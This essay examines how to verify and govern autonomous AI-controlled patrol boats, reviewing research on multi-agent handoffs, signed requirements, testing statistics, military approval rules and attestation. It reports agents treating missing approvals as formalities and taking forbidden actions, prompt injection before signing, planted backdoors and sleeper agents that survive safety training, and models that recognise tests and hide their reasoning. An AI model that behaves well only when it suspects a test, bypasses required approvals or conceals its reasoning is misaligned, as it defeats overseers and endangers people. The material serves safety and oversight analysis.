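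Information can also get lost on the way up. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, had models check bank customers under a set of written rules, either as a single agent or as a coordinator with specialised subagents. They counted how often a relevant fact found by one agent failed to reach the agent that needed it. The single agent lost nothing because it had no handoffs. With a coordinator, a model with 32 billion weights lost 22 of 26 facts, while the stronger gpt-4.1-mini lost only 1 of 18. The counts are small, and the models handled very few cases entirely correctly under any arrangement, but the gap suggests that stronger models write better summaries.

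The bank missed some cases it should have escalated because a summary left out a sign of risk. It also escalated harmless cases because a summary left out a fact that cleared the customer, such as a date of birth that didn't match the politician's on a watch list. At sea, a summary might drop a detail such as "no weapons visible, nets on deck".

A system can also stop treating a requirement as binding even though the requirement is still in the text. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used invented office tasks in which some action needed an approval that nobody had given. A reviewing model spotted the missing approval every time. A second model then wrote a handoff note, and a third read the note and chose an action. In one note, the second model described the missing approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The third model acknowledged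 that the approval was missing but still sent the document.

When the reviewer's finding went through unchanged, the last model never took a forbidden action. When the note left the approval for the next agent to sort out, the last model took one 60.8 per cent of the time. Passing the finding through several rounds of summary weakened it in 97.2 per cent of notes and led to forbidden actions in 31.9 per cent of runs. The researchers set up each kind of handoff on purpose, so these rates measure how much harm such notes do but not how common they are. Across all the conditions in the main experiment, the share of forbidden actions also varied widely by model, from zero for GPT-5.4-mini to 58.3 per cent for one version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

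Sun and colleagues put the full requirement back into 64 damaged notes and ran the last step again. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2 per cent to zero. The navy could likewise send every boat the signed sentence word for word along with its task. The sentence is 20 words long, so it would add almost nothing to the message, and the boat's software can verify the signatures itself. The boat's model would still have to reconcile the sentence with a task that may contradict it.

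### Signing what one agent tells another

A more ambitious idea is to sign the requirements that pass between agents and have ordinary code enforce them. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested this on invented office requests. Each request had three settings to fill in, two mandatory requirements, some preferences and some irrelevant sentences. A typical requirement reads: "If 'security_review' is 1, then 'vendor_vpn' must be 0." The agents worked in a fixed sequence:

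1. An orchestrator, the only agent that reads the request, writes a handoff.
2. A relay delivers the handoff to two workers and a merger.
3. Each worker proposes values for its own settings.
4. The merger combines the proposals into a final decision.
5. In the versions with a check, the system sends a faulty decision back once for repair, and refuses to act if the check fails again.

In the signed version, the orchestrator writes each requirement as an exact quotation from the request, with a formula that a program can test. Ordinary code discards any item whose quotation does not appear in the request, then signs the list. Code checks the signature when the list arrives and, at the end, tests the decision against every formula. The experiments used one secret key for both signing and checking, but a later replay with public-key signatures gave the same verdict on every stored list.

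The researchers ran the sequence under five conditions. One had no attack, and in another the relay only shortened the handoff. In the other three, an attacker tried to change a requirement. In one of these, the relay rewrote the requirement, for example from "must be 0" to "should ideally be 0". In another, a worker received a false notice that the requester had revised it, and in the third, the merger received a false notice that it was only advisory.

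With the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, when the orchestrator sent requirements as a plain structured list, 69.4 per cent of runs under attack ended in an unsafe decision (one that broke a requirement). When the requirements were signed and checked, 9.0 per cent did. A version with the same check but no signature separates the effect of the check from that of the signature.

| Unsafe decisions, Qwen3-8B | Plain list | Checked, unsigned | Checked and signed |
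|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Relay rewrites a requirement | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0.0% |
| False notice to a worker | 64.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| False notice to the merger | 52.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The signature mattered only when the relay rewrote a requirement, but in that case it was decisive, because without it the code enforced the forged version. The rest of the fall came from checking decisions in code, which would work just as well without cryptography as long as nobody altered the list in transit.

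Much of the signed system's safety also came from refusing to act. When the relay tampered with the list, it refused in 97.9 per cent of runs and never completed the task correctly. Refusing is the right response to a forged order, but it means an attacker who can alter messages can still stop the work. With no attack, the signed system got 43.8 per cent of decisions right, the same share as the plain list, and refused in another 39.6 per cent.

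The protection against tampering also held with two further models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b. When an attacker rewrote the requirements, the plain list led to unsafe decisions in 83.3 and 100 per cent of runs respectively, and the signed list led to none. Without an attacker, both models were already reliable, and unsafe decisions were slightly more common with the signed list, rising from 2.8 to 11.1 per cent and from 8.3 to 16.7 per cent. Each rise amounts to three cases in 36 and may be due to chance. A plausible cause is that the code enforces whatever the orchestrator wrote down, including its mistakes.

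### Mistakes that the signature preserves

Chen and colleagues next attacked the step before signing by adding a single line to the text that the orchestrator reads. Depending on the run, the line withdrew a requirement, reworded it or told the orchestrator to leave it out. They later tested an automatic check that can refuse to sign a suspicious list.

| With signed requirements | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
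|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe decisions, no attack | 14.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Unsafe decisions, line added before signing | 37.5% | 63.9% | 97.2% |
| The same attack, with the pre-signing check | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmless requests that the check refused | 45.8% | 11.1% | 22.2% |

The attack led to 76 unsafe decisions across the three models. In every case, the list was already wrong when the code signed it, and the signature was valid. The rule about exact quotations did not help, because the attacker's line was in the text the orchestrator had received and so counted as a genuine source.

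Even without an attacker, the list can be wrong. Qwen3-8B captured the most important requirement in only 80.9 per cent of its lists when nobody interfered. It also listed preferences as requirements, and these errors made up 54 of the 139 items that the code kept. When the researchers supplied correct lists, the same model made no unsafe decisions in any of the five conditions.

The signature kept the dishonest relay from changing the orchestrator's requirements, but it preserved the orchestrator's errors just as reliably. An AP2 signature similarly protects a cart even if a false product description influenced its contents before signing.

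The pre-signing check looks for words such as "must" and "never" in the request and refuses to sign if a sentence containing one has no matching item in the list. This completeness test caught all 76 unsafe decisions. It blocked fewer correct decisions than the number of refused harmless requests in the table. Of the 22 harmless requests it refused for Qwen3-8B, seven would have ended in an unsafe decision, eleven would have failed anyway, and the system would have handled four correctly. The check blocked one correct decision for gpt-oss-20b and none for gemma-4-12b.

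Chen and colleagues call the result a best case. They used three fixed wordings for the attack and took some of the check's word lists from those same wordings. An attacker who worded the attack differently, or who quoted the original sentence but changed a number in the formula, might well get past the check. They also recommend having a person confirm important requirements before signing, but they did not test this.

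Parts of the patrol order would suit such a list, because a program can test whether 72 hours have passed and whether a boat is inside the zone. "Hostile intent" has no formula, so the coordinating model would have to generate one. It might quote the officials' sentence exactly and attach the condition "closing speed above 25 knots". The quotation would match, the officials' signatures on the order and the coordinator's signature on the list would be valid, and all forty boats would enforce a threshold that no official had chosen. If the officials read the list before it went out, they could reject the number, but they would then be approving a coded rule, which has the lifeboat problem.

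## What testing before approval can show and when it must be repeated

Before the three officials sign, the supplier could run the order and the exact bundle of files through thousands of simulated encounters and show them the results. The officials would then be approving a tested system and would not have to rely on reading the order, much as an airline relies on test flights when it buys an aircraft.

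Testing before approval addresses many of the difficulties described so far. A test covers the weights, template, settings and order together, so nobody has to predict how they will interact. It also shows how the model interprets "hostile intent" in the cases the testers chose. But a test covers only a sample of cases, and the officials also need to know what the system will decide in others.

### What a clean record proves

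Suppose the testers run 3,000 encounters and the model never fires on a harmless vessel. If each encounter has an independent probability *p* of ending in such a failure, the chance of a clean record in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An unreliable model can be lucky, so the testers look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

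The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the rate may still be as high as 0.1 per cent. At that rate, the fleet would make about 20 such mistakes in 20,000 decisions, the number it makes in a little over eight hours of patrol.

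| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 20,000 decisions at that rate | Failures in the full 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 | 1,728 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 173 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 | 17 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.2 | 1.7 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. The tests only make higher rates implausible.

To keep the chance of any failure during the patrol below 1 per cent, the failure rate must be below about one in 17 million encounters, as calculated earlier. Demonstrating that rate would take more than 50 million tests without a failure. One simulator running an encounter every second would need about 20 months, but forty simulators would need only 15 days. A rich navy could afford that, so the number of tests is not the main obstacle.

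The bound also assumes that the supplier tested one version of the system once. Suppose a supplier builds ten versions that each fail 0.1 per cent of the time. Each has a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure, so there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes. If the supplier shows the officials only that one, its clean record is very weak evidence of a low failure rate. If engineers change the model after a failure, the count should start again, because the earlier clean tests were of a different system.

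Reviewers must also recognise each failure. That is easy if the boat rams a pier, but harder if it fires on a trawler whose intentions are disputable. If the reviewers notice only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 apparently clean tests doubles to 0.2 per cent.

### Repetitive tests and unfamiliar seas

Simulated encounters are often not independent, because testers make many of them by varying a few scenarios. Suppose the 3,000 encounters consist of 30 scenarios with 100 small variations each. If the model treats all the variations of a scenario alike, the testers have in effect run 30 tests, and the upper bound is about 10 per cent. For less extreme cases, statisticians use a correction. With *m* variations per scenario and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, the effective number of tests is:

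$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

A correlation of only 0.1 reduces 3,000 tests to about 275, which raises the bound to 1.1 per cent.

The tests must also resemble the patrol. With *c* for the context, as before, the failure rate in tests and the rate at sea are two averages over the same model:

$$p_{\text{test}} = \sum_c P(\text{fail} \mid c)\,P_{\text{test}}(c) \qquad p_{\text{sea}} = \sum_c P(\text{fail} \mid c)\,P_{\text{sea}}(c)$$

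Suppose a model fails in 5 per cent of encounters during storms and never otherwise, and storms make up 1 per cent of the tests. Its failure rate in testing is 0.05 per cent, so it has a 22 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If 30 per cent of the patrol's encounters then happen in storms, the failure rate rises to 1.5 per cent, or 300 failures in 20,000 decisions, even though the model's files are unchanged.

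Testers can allow for differences they know about between the tests and conditions at sea. If no kind of encounter is more than *k* times as common at sea as in the tests, the failure rate at sea is at most *k* times the rate in testing. Here *k* is 30, so the bound of 0.1 per cent in testing becomes 3 per cent at sea. Testing storms separately gives a tighter bound, but testers can do this only if they have thought of storms.

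An enemy makes *k* unlimited. Suppose one radio message in ten million would make the model fire on a fishing boat. A set of 3,000 random messages has about a 0.03 per cent chance of including one, yet an enemy who has found such a message can send it every time. The enemy could find it by experimenting on a copy of the model, which is easy if the boats run an open-weight one. Against such an opponent, the officials need to know the worst case and not the average:

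$$p_{\text{enemy}} = \max_c P(\text{fail} \mid c)$$

A red team, a group of testers who attack the system as an adversary would, can find some of these failures before real attackers do. If the team finds nothing, that shows only that those testers failed with those methods in the time they had. It can't be used to calculate how likely the next attacker is to succeed. Rewording alone made the attacks on AP2's shopping agent far more successful, so a defence that withstands the first round of attacks may still fail when they are reworded.

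### Looking for hidden behaviour in the weights

The officials might ask engineers to inspect the model directly, especially if they fear a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has hidden in the weights and that appears only under a rare condition. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) points out that neither a signature nor a matching checksum rules out a backdoor.

In an ordinary program, a reviewer can search for the line that fires the gun and read the conditions around it. A language model has no such line, and whether it fires depends on billions of numbers, most of which also contribute to unrelated behaviour.

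There is also a mathematical reason for doubt. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied a dishonest company that trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) for a customer. They called a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test *D* can tell an honest model from a backdoored one noticeably better than by guessing:

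$$\left|\,P[D(\text{honest}) = 1] - P[D(\text{backdoored}) = 1]\,\right| \le \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

Here λ measures the length of the secret key, and "negl" stands for a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any power of λ. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ.

They proved two results with different assumptions. The first applies to any classifier, but only if the inspector can only submit inputs and look at outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, the company can build a backdoored version, and no efficient inspector can find even one input on which it differs from the original. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature, which the inspector cannot forge. Digital signatures, which protect the patrol order, can therefore also hide a fault from inspectors who test the boats in this way.

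The second result holds even if the inspector has all the weights and the training data. It covers only a few simple kinds of model, such as a classifier applied to random features of the input. It also assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. Nobody has proved this, though cryptographers widely believe similar assumptions.

Together, the two results rule out an inspection method that is certain to find any backdoor in any model, however clever the person who planted it, so the officials cannot ask for one. The second result does not cover language models, and neither shows that today's language models contain backdoors or that all backdoors are undetectable.

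Ordinary safety training may leave a hidden behaviour in place. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave well except under a particular condition, then applied the standard safety methods of the time. The hidden behaviour survived, most persistently in the largest models. One method, which trained the models on inputs that provoked bad behaviour, taught them to recognise the condition more precisely, so they looked safer to a tester who didn't know the condition.

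Later that year, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a simple classifier that read these models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. But the researchers tested it on models they knew were backdoored, and did not establish that it would work on a model whose fault had arisen differently.

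The detection results from 2026 are mixed too. Tanveer tested a scanner on 22 models, five with backdoors and 17 without. It classified four of the five as backdoored and rated the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so it never cleared a model. A navy that used it to vet an honest supplier's model would probably get "suspicious", the same verdict the scanner gave the backdoored model it missed.

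The sample is also small. Detecting four out of five is compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a true detection rate as low as 34 per cent. Wrongly flagging none of the 17 clean models is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 16 per cent. Tanveer describes the 22 models as a development set, and scanners tend to do worse on models that were not used to design them. Tanveer presents the tool as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look, and it is useful for that.

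### What Rice's theorem rules out

According to Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no program can correctly decide for every possible program whether that program has a given property of behaviour. The only exceptions are properties that all programs share or that none has. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that nobody can ever verify an AI system.

If a checker could always decide whether a program ever outputs "fire", it could also decide whether any program ever finishes. For any program *Q*, we can write a new program that runs *Q* silently and outputs "fire" if *Q* finishes. The checker could then decide whether *Q* finishes by checking whether the new program ever outputs "fire". Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide in every case whether a program finishes, so no such checker can exist.

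Engineers can still verify some programs. For example, a program that always outputs "hold" never fires. The theorem also concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, whereas a boat's computer has finite memory and its model reads a limited amount of text. In principle, engineers could try every possible input, record every output and settle the matter with certainty.

In practice, testers cannot try every possible input. An hour of reports comes to about 12,000 words, or roughly 16,000 tokens. With a list of 50,000 possible tokens, the number of possible inputs of that length has about 75,000 digits. Some methods can prove properties of a network without trying every input. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, did this for aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, but language models are far larger.

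A proof would also need an exact statement of what to prove. The collision-avoidance networks take a few measurements, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, so engineers can write a formula for a safe response. The rule "never fire on a harmless vessel" has no such formula in terms of radar tracks and radio calls, and even unlimited computing power would not provide one.

### When the model suspects a test

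The calculations so far assume that a model behaves the same in a test as in the same situation at sea. But a language model may notice that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 per cent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as people intend.

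A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and may behave the same way regardless. But there is evidence that this belief can affect how a model responds. In Chupilkin's experiment, models said they were much less willing to start a war when the prompt told them they were being tested.

In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects one in 96 per cent of 3,000 clean encounters, only the other 120 provide evidence about how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The upper bound on its failure rate in such encounters is 3/120, or 2.5 per cent. At that rate, it would fail 500 times in 20,000 decisions.

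The rate at sea depends on how often the model is suspicious there too. With *q* for the share of decisions at sea in which it suspects a test, *a* for its failure rate when suspicious and *u* for its rate otherwise:

$$p_{\text{sea}} = q\,a + (1-q)\,u$$

The danger comes from a model that can distinguish a simulated patrol from a real one, because it may behave differently at sea than it did in testing. A simulation contains many clues, such as radar tracks that are too smooth, or a crisis that happens to force a choice between the two halves of the order. A model that treated every patrol as a test, including real ones, would behave at sea as it had in testing.

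Testers often read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it suspects it is being tested, but this method is becoming less reliable. The Institute also found that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. If a future model mentions tests in only 5 per cent of cases, it may suspect them less often, or it may have stopped writing its suspicions down.

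One remedy is to test on real patrols, with human crews making the decisions while the model receives the live reports and proposes commands that nobody carries out. The model would have far fewer clues that its commands had no effect. Forty boats would collect 172,800 proposed decisions in 72 hours, though many would be near-duplicates. But the trial would not show what the model's commands would have led to. If it proposed a hail and the crew stayed silent, nobody would learn how the trawler would have replied or what the model would have done next. Real attacks would also be rare, so the trial would reveal little about how the model responds to an enemy.

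### American rules on approving autonomous weapons

The US military's main rules on when to test an autonomous weapon and who must approve it are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator, which would include the patrol boats.

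Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military puts it into use. The exemptions cover weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, some supervised defences against incoming attacks, and non-lethal uses such as jamming equipment. The patrol boats would probably not be exempt, because they choose for themselves when to use force against crewed vessels.

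Before a weapon enters use, the three officials must verify, among other things, that:

- tests have assessed its reliability under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action;
- commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force";
- someone is monitoring for changes in its environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures;
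- lawyers have completed a review.

The Department of Defense does not define "appropriate levels" or give a maximum failure rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing them to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. One of its under secretaries is responsible for setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Without a maximum failure rate, testers cannot use the rule of three to work out how many tests are enough. If the acceptable rate of wrongful attacks were one in 1,000, then 3,000 tests without a wrongful attack would be enough, but a rate of one in a million would require three million.

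The directive is stricter about when testing must be repeated. After initial operational testing, any further change to the system requires appropriate testing to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features. A full new senior review is required only if a change in the weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures takes it "substantially" outside what the officials approved. Some of these changes would leave every signature on the system's prompt, configuration and weights valid.

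| Change | Does the signed bundle still pass the check? | Requirement under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | No | Testing, and a new senior review if the change is substantial |
| Security fix to the serving program | No | Testing that safety features still work |
| Same boats move from open sea to a busy fishing ground | Yes | A new senior review if the environment is substantially different |
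| Enemy learns to imitate distress calls | Yes | A new senior review if the expected countermeasures are substantially different |
| New order within the approved missions | Yes | No new senior review |

The last row matters most to the three officials in the patrol case. Senior reviewers approve a weapon for a set of missions, and commanders issue orders within that set. The directive does not require a new test of each order's wording. This is reasonable for conventional software with a fixed menu of missions, but a new sentence can change a language model's behaviour as much as a new component would, as the three lines in Grok's prompt did. A careful navy would therefore treat an order's wording as part of the system it tests.

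The Department of Defense requires tests to confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", so that engineers can quickly correct dangerous behaviour. But each correction makes some of the earlier test results less relevant.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the separate chapter on testing. The review may have been rare. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019, more than six years after the department introduced the original directive, that no weapon had yet had to undergo the review.

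### Testing rules that leave out language models

The Department of Defense's manual for testing AI, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires independent testers to keep a set of test data that the developers never see, including situations unlike those in training. This makes it harder for a supplier to tune a model to the test, though this protection weakens if the supplier keeps submitting new versions and learning the results. Testers must also consider how compressing a model affects it and assess how well users can predict what the system will do.

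Each program manager must write down in advance what will trigger new testing once the system is in use. A separate plan must provide for monitoring changes in the design or environment that may require more tests. For the patrol, the triggers might include any new model version, a month without tests against current enemy tactics, or the first encounter in which a boat's proposal surprises its supervising officer.

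However, the manual as issued in December 2024 does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, a method that trains models through rewards. The Department of Defense planned to include them once testing procedures had matured. Language models are generative AI, so the manual would not cover the language model that is the patrol boats' most important component. The general testing requirements of Directive 3000.09 would still apply.

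A newer instruction fills part of this gap. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), from the Department of War (the current name of the Department of Defense), has been in force since 8 September and covers nearly all the department's software. It requires a cryptographically verifiable chain of custody for software and its components. For every capability that uses AI, it separately requires measurable performance benchmarks, satisfactory results before deployment and continuous monitoring in operation.

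The Department of War asks for proof of origin and evidence of performance separately, which is the right approach. But benchmarks measure average performance, and monitoring detects a failure only after it has begun. If an AI-controlled boat wrongly sinks a vessel, an alert an hour later can only protect other vessels. Continuous monitoring is much better suited to office software, where an operator can often undo a mistake.

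### The revision ordered in June 2026

These rules are changing. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the latest update to January 2023, but the primer may predate the deadline.

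In the memorandum, the White House also told national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would forbid a supplier from quietly replacing the patrol boats' model, but it leaves open what counts as a material change. A contract could settle this by requiring the supplier to give notice of every change to the bundle's hash and letting the government decide which changes are material.

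The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. That is little time for a problem as hard as detecting whether a model is behaving differently because the situation resembles a test. US Senator Gallego made a similar complaint about the directive in a June 2026 letter, which questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire (Gallego, 2026).

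CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a broader change, in which the department would treat the software that combines sensor reports, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Installing a new model on the same boats would then be harder to describe as routine maintenance.

Congress may write the directive's reviews into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the 2027 defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed on 10 June. The draft would also set criteria for testing and create a database of failures and near misses. Systems would have to let operators intervene, and keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. These provisions become law only if both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, and it is unclear whether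 this has happened.

The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. A stricter testing law would achieve little without the money to run the tests.

### Cars and their software numbers

Car makers face a similar problem, because a car that passed its safety tests may receive new software years later. The United Nations' Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, ties approval to software versions. Authorities approve a type of car under many regulations, such as those for steering and braking. For each, the manufacturer can assign a number that identifies the approved software. The steering number is called R79SWIN, after Regulation 79.

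Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects anything the approval covers. A change to the music player normally does not, but a steering update might. If it does, the manufacturer must return to the approval authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one, and the software number changes. The manufacturer must also protect updates against tampering, keep records of them and be able to check that the software in a car matches its number. The authority certifies the manufacturer's whole process for managing updates, and the certificate lasts three years.

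The arrangement avoids the main drawback of signing everything, which is that any edit changes the hash. The steering number changes only after an edit that matters for the approval. An order to the boats could likewise name an approved behaviour class instead of one exact bundle, and a technical authority could admit minor fixes to that class without going back to the three officials.

But a car maker can usually tell which functions an update affects, because separate programs control the music and the steering. In a language model, the same weights produce both the radio greeting and the decision whether to fire, so extra training meant to improve the greeting could also change the decision. Steering and braking also have physical tests with agreed limits, which an authority can repeat after an update to compare the measurements. No comparable measurement exists for a judgement of hostile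 intent, so the authority would have to rely on samples of encounters.

### How much to repeat after a change

Engineers can sometimes avoid repeating the whole set of tests. If a new version fails in some encounter, either the old version failed there too or the two versions behaved differently. With *d* for the share of encounters in which their actions differ, this gives:

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + d$$

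Measuring *d* takes little work, because nobody has to judge which action was right. Suppose engineers fix a security hole in the serving program and run both versions on three million recorded encounters. If the commands always match and the encounters are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound on *d* of one in a million. If the old version also passed 3,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent, and adding the two bounds gives at most 0.1001 per cent for the new version. That figure holds with at least 90 per cent confidence, since each of the two bounds has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong.

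The comparison needs repeatable software, because otherwise rounding could make the versions differ for reasons unrelated to the fix. It also works only for small changes. In the earlier example of a model update, the old and new models got different results in 90 of 1,000 encounters, so the old record would be almost useless for judging the new model, and the testers would have to start again.

The comparison also does not protect against a dishonest engineer. Recorded encounters contain only situations that have already occurred, and someone who hid a new behaviour in the fix would make it depend on a situation that had not. The comparison tests both versions under only one set of conditions. If the fishing season opens or the enemy changes tactics, the navy needs new encounters and people to judge them, even if no file on any boat has changed.

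## Signing limits and actions instead of instructions

Testing gives the officials an estimate of how often the boats will do something wrong. For some actions they can have a guarantee instead, because ordinary code can refuse to carry out a command whatever the model outputs. The officials would sign limits on the boats' actions, or sign individual actions, as well as the order. Such code helps only if it is running on the boats, so proof of which software is running, the weakest measure, also supports the stronger ones.

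### Proof that the approved software is running

The boat's own software checks the signature on the bundle, so an intruder who replaced that software could make it accept any bundle. Remote attestation moves part of the check into hardware. A trusted execution environment is a region of a processor that the rest of the machine, even its operating system, cannot read or alter. When a program loads there, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a protected key. Someone elsewhere can then compare the hash with the approved program's hash.

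Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built this for chat agents whose developers claim to run a safety filter. The inputs are a public program *f* that contains the filter, the user's message *x* and the developer's private agent. The program produces a reply *r*, and the hardware signs two hashes:

$$m = \text{Hash}(f) \qquad d = \text{Hash}(x, r)$$

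The user checks that the signature traces back to the hardware platform, that *m* matches the published program, and that *d* matches the message and the reply. In simulated attacks, these checks detected all 10 changes to the filter's code, all 100 altered attestations and all 100 altered replies.

A valid attestation shows that this program handled this message and gave this reply. The user still has to trust the platform's owner and trust that *f* has no flaw that lets the private agent get around the filter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes attestation as evidence of the software's state at launch, so if an attacker takes over the program while it is running, the launch hash will still be correct.

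The protected environment made replies and filtering 25 to 38 per cent slower, and the machine cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one. The filter was the weaker part, because Llama Guard 3, one of the two that Jin and colleagues tried, recognised just 54 per cent of unsafe content. A user could therefore hold valid proof that the filter had run on a harmful reply it missed. The researchers warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

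For the patrol, fleet command could withhold the order from any boat that fails to attest to the approved bundle. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job. A boat might then sign a statement that it stayed in its sector and fired no shots. An official would learn much more from that statement than from a hash, but only after the boat had acted, and only about constraints that code can check.

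### Proof that an output came from the approved model

If a model on shore steers the boats, the navy may also want proof that a given command came from that model. The strongest kind is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a company show mathematically that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needs about 2,646 seconds to prove one token from a model with seven billion weights, so proving a 20-token command would take nearly fifteen hours.

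*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a sample of the model's layers, and scales to models with 70 billion weights. However, the proof covers a standardised replay of the calculation and is not evidence that the original run took place.

Karvonen and colleagues use a much cheaper method, in which a verifier with a trusted copy of the model repeats the calculation with the same seed. Many runtimes sample by adding a random number *g*, fixed by the seed, to each option's score *z* and picking the highest total:

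$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + T g_i)$$

In the earlier example, "hold" scored 3, "hail" 2 and "fire" 0. Suppose the temperature *T* is 1 and the seed adds 0.1, 1.6 and 0.5. The totals are 3.1, 3.6 and 0.5, so a server that follows the procedure outputs "hail". If the server reports "fire" instead, the gap between the two totals is 3.1, far more than rounding would normally explain.

Tokens from honest servers matched the verifier's more than 98 per cent of the time. The verifier could distinguish a 4-bit compressed model from the original almost perfectly by averaging the shortfalls over 300 tokens. If inference were deterministic, the verifier could use a simpler test and require every token to match.

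Checks without a shared seed prove less than checks with one. In some methods, the provider sends fingerprints of the model's internal activity, and the verifier recomputes them from the text. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the real model afterwards and submit matching fingerprints.

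The verifier needs a clean copy of the model and an honest record of the seed and the inputs. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the checks on separate, isolated hardware, so that an attacker who controls the main server doesn't also control the verifier. If the approved model issues a command to fire on a fishing boat, the command will still pass the check, because it did come from that model.

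### Orders that can only become stricter

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose authenticated prompts to stop an order from gaining authority as agents pass it on, as happened when the coordinating model told boat 12 to "engage hostile ones". Each prompt carries its text, its parent's signature, the original human request, and a policy that lists allowed resources, denied resources and constraints. When an agent writes a new prompt, software works out the new policy:

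$$\text{Allowed}_{\text{new}} = \text{Allowed}_{\text{parent}} \cap \text{Allowed}_{\text{tool}} \cap \text{Allowed}_{\text{organisation}}$$

$$\text{Denied}_{\text{new}} = \text{Denied}_{\text{parent}} \cup \text{Denied}_{\text{tool}} \cup \text{Denied}_{\text{organisation}}$$

It also keeps the strictest version of each constraint. Because an intersection never adds an item and a union never removes one, permissions can only shrink as the prompt passes from agent to agent. Code checks the signatures and the policy before a tool runs.

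Suppose the signed order allows steering, hailing and warning shots but forbids aimed fire. The coordinator can still write "engage hostile ones", but boat 12 cannot carry out aimed fire. If the officials had allowed aimed fire, the boat would inherit the permission, and the garbled sentence would influence how the model used it, because the scheme preserves the limits on authority but not the meaning of the order.

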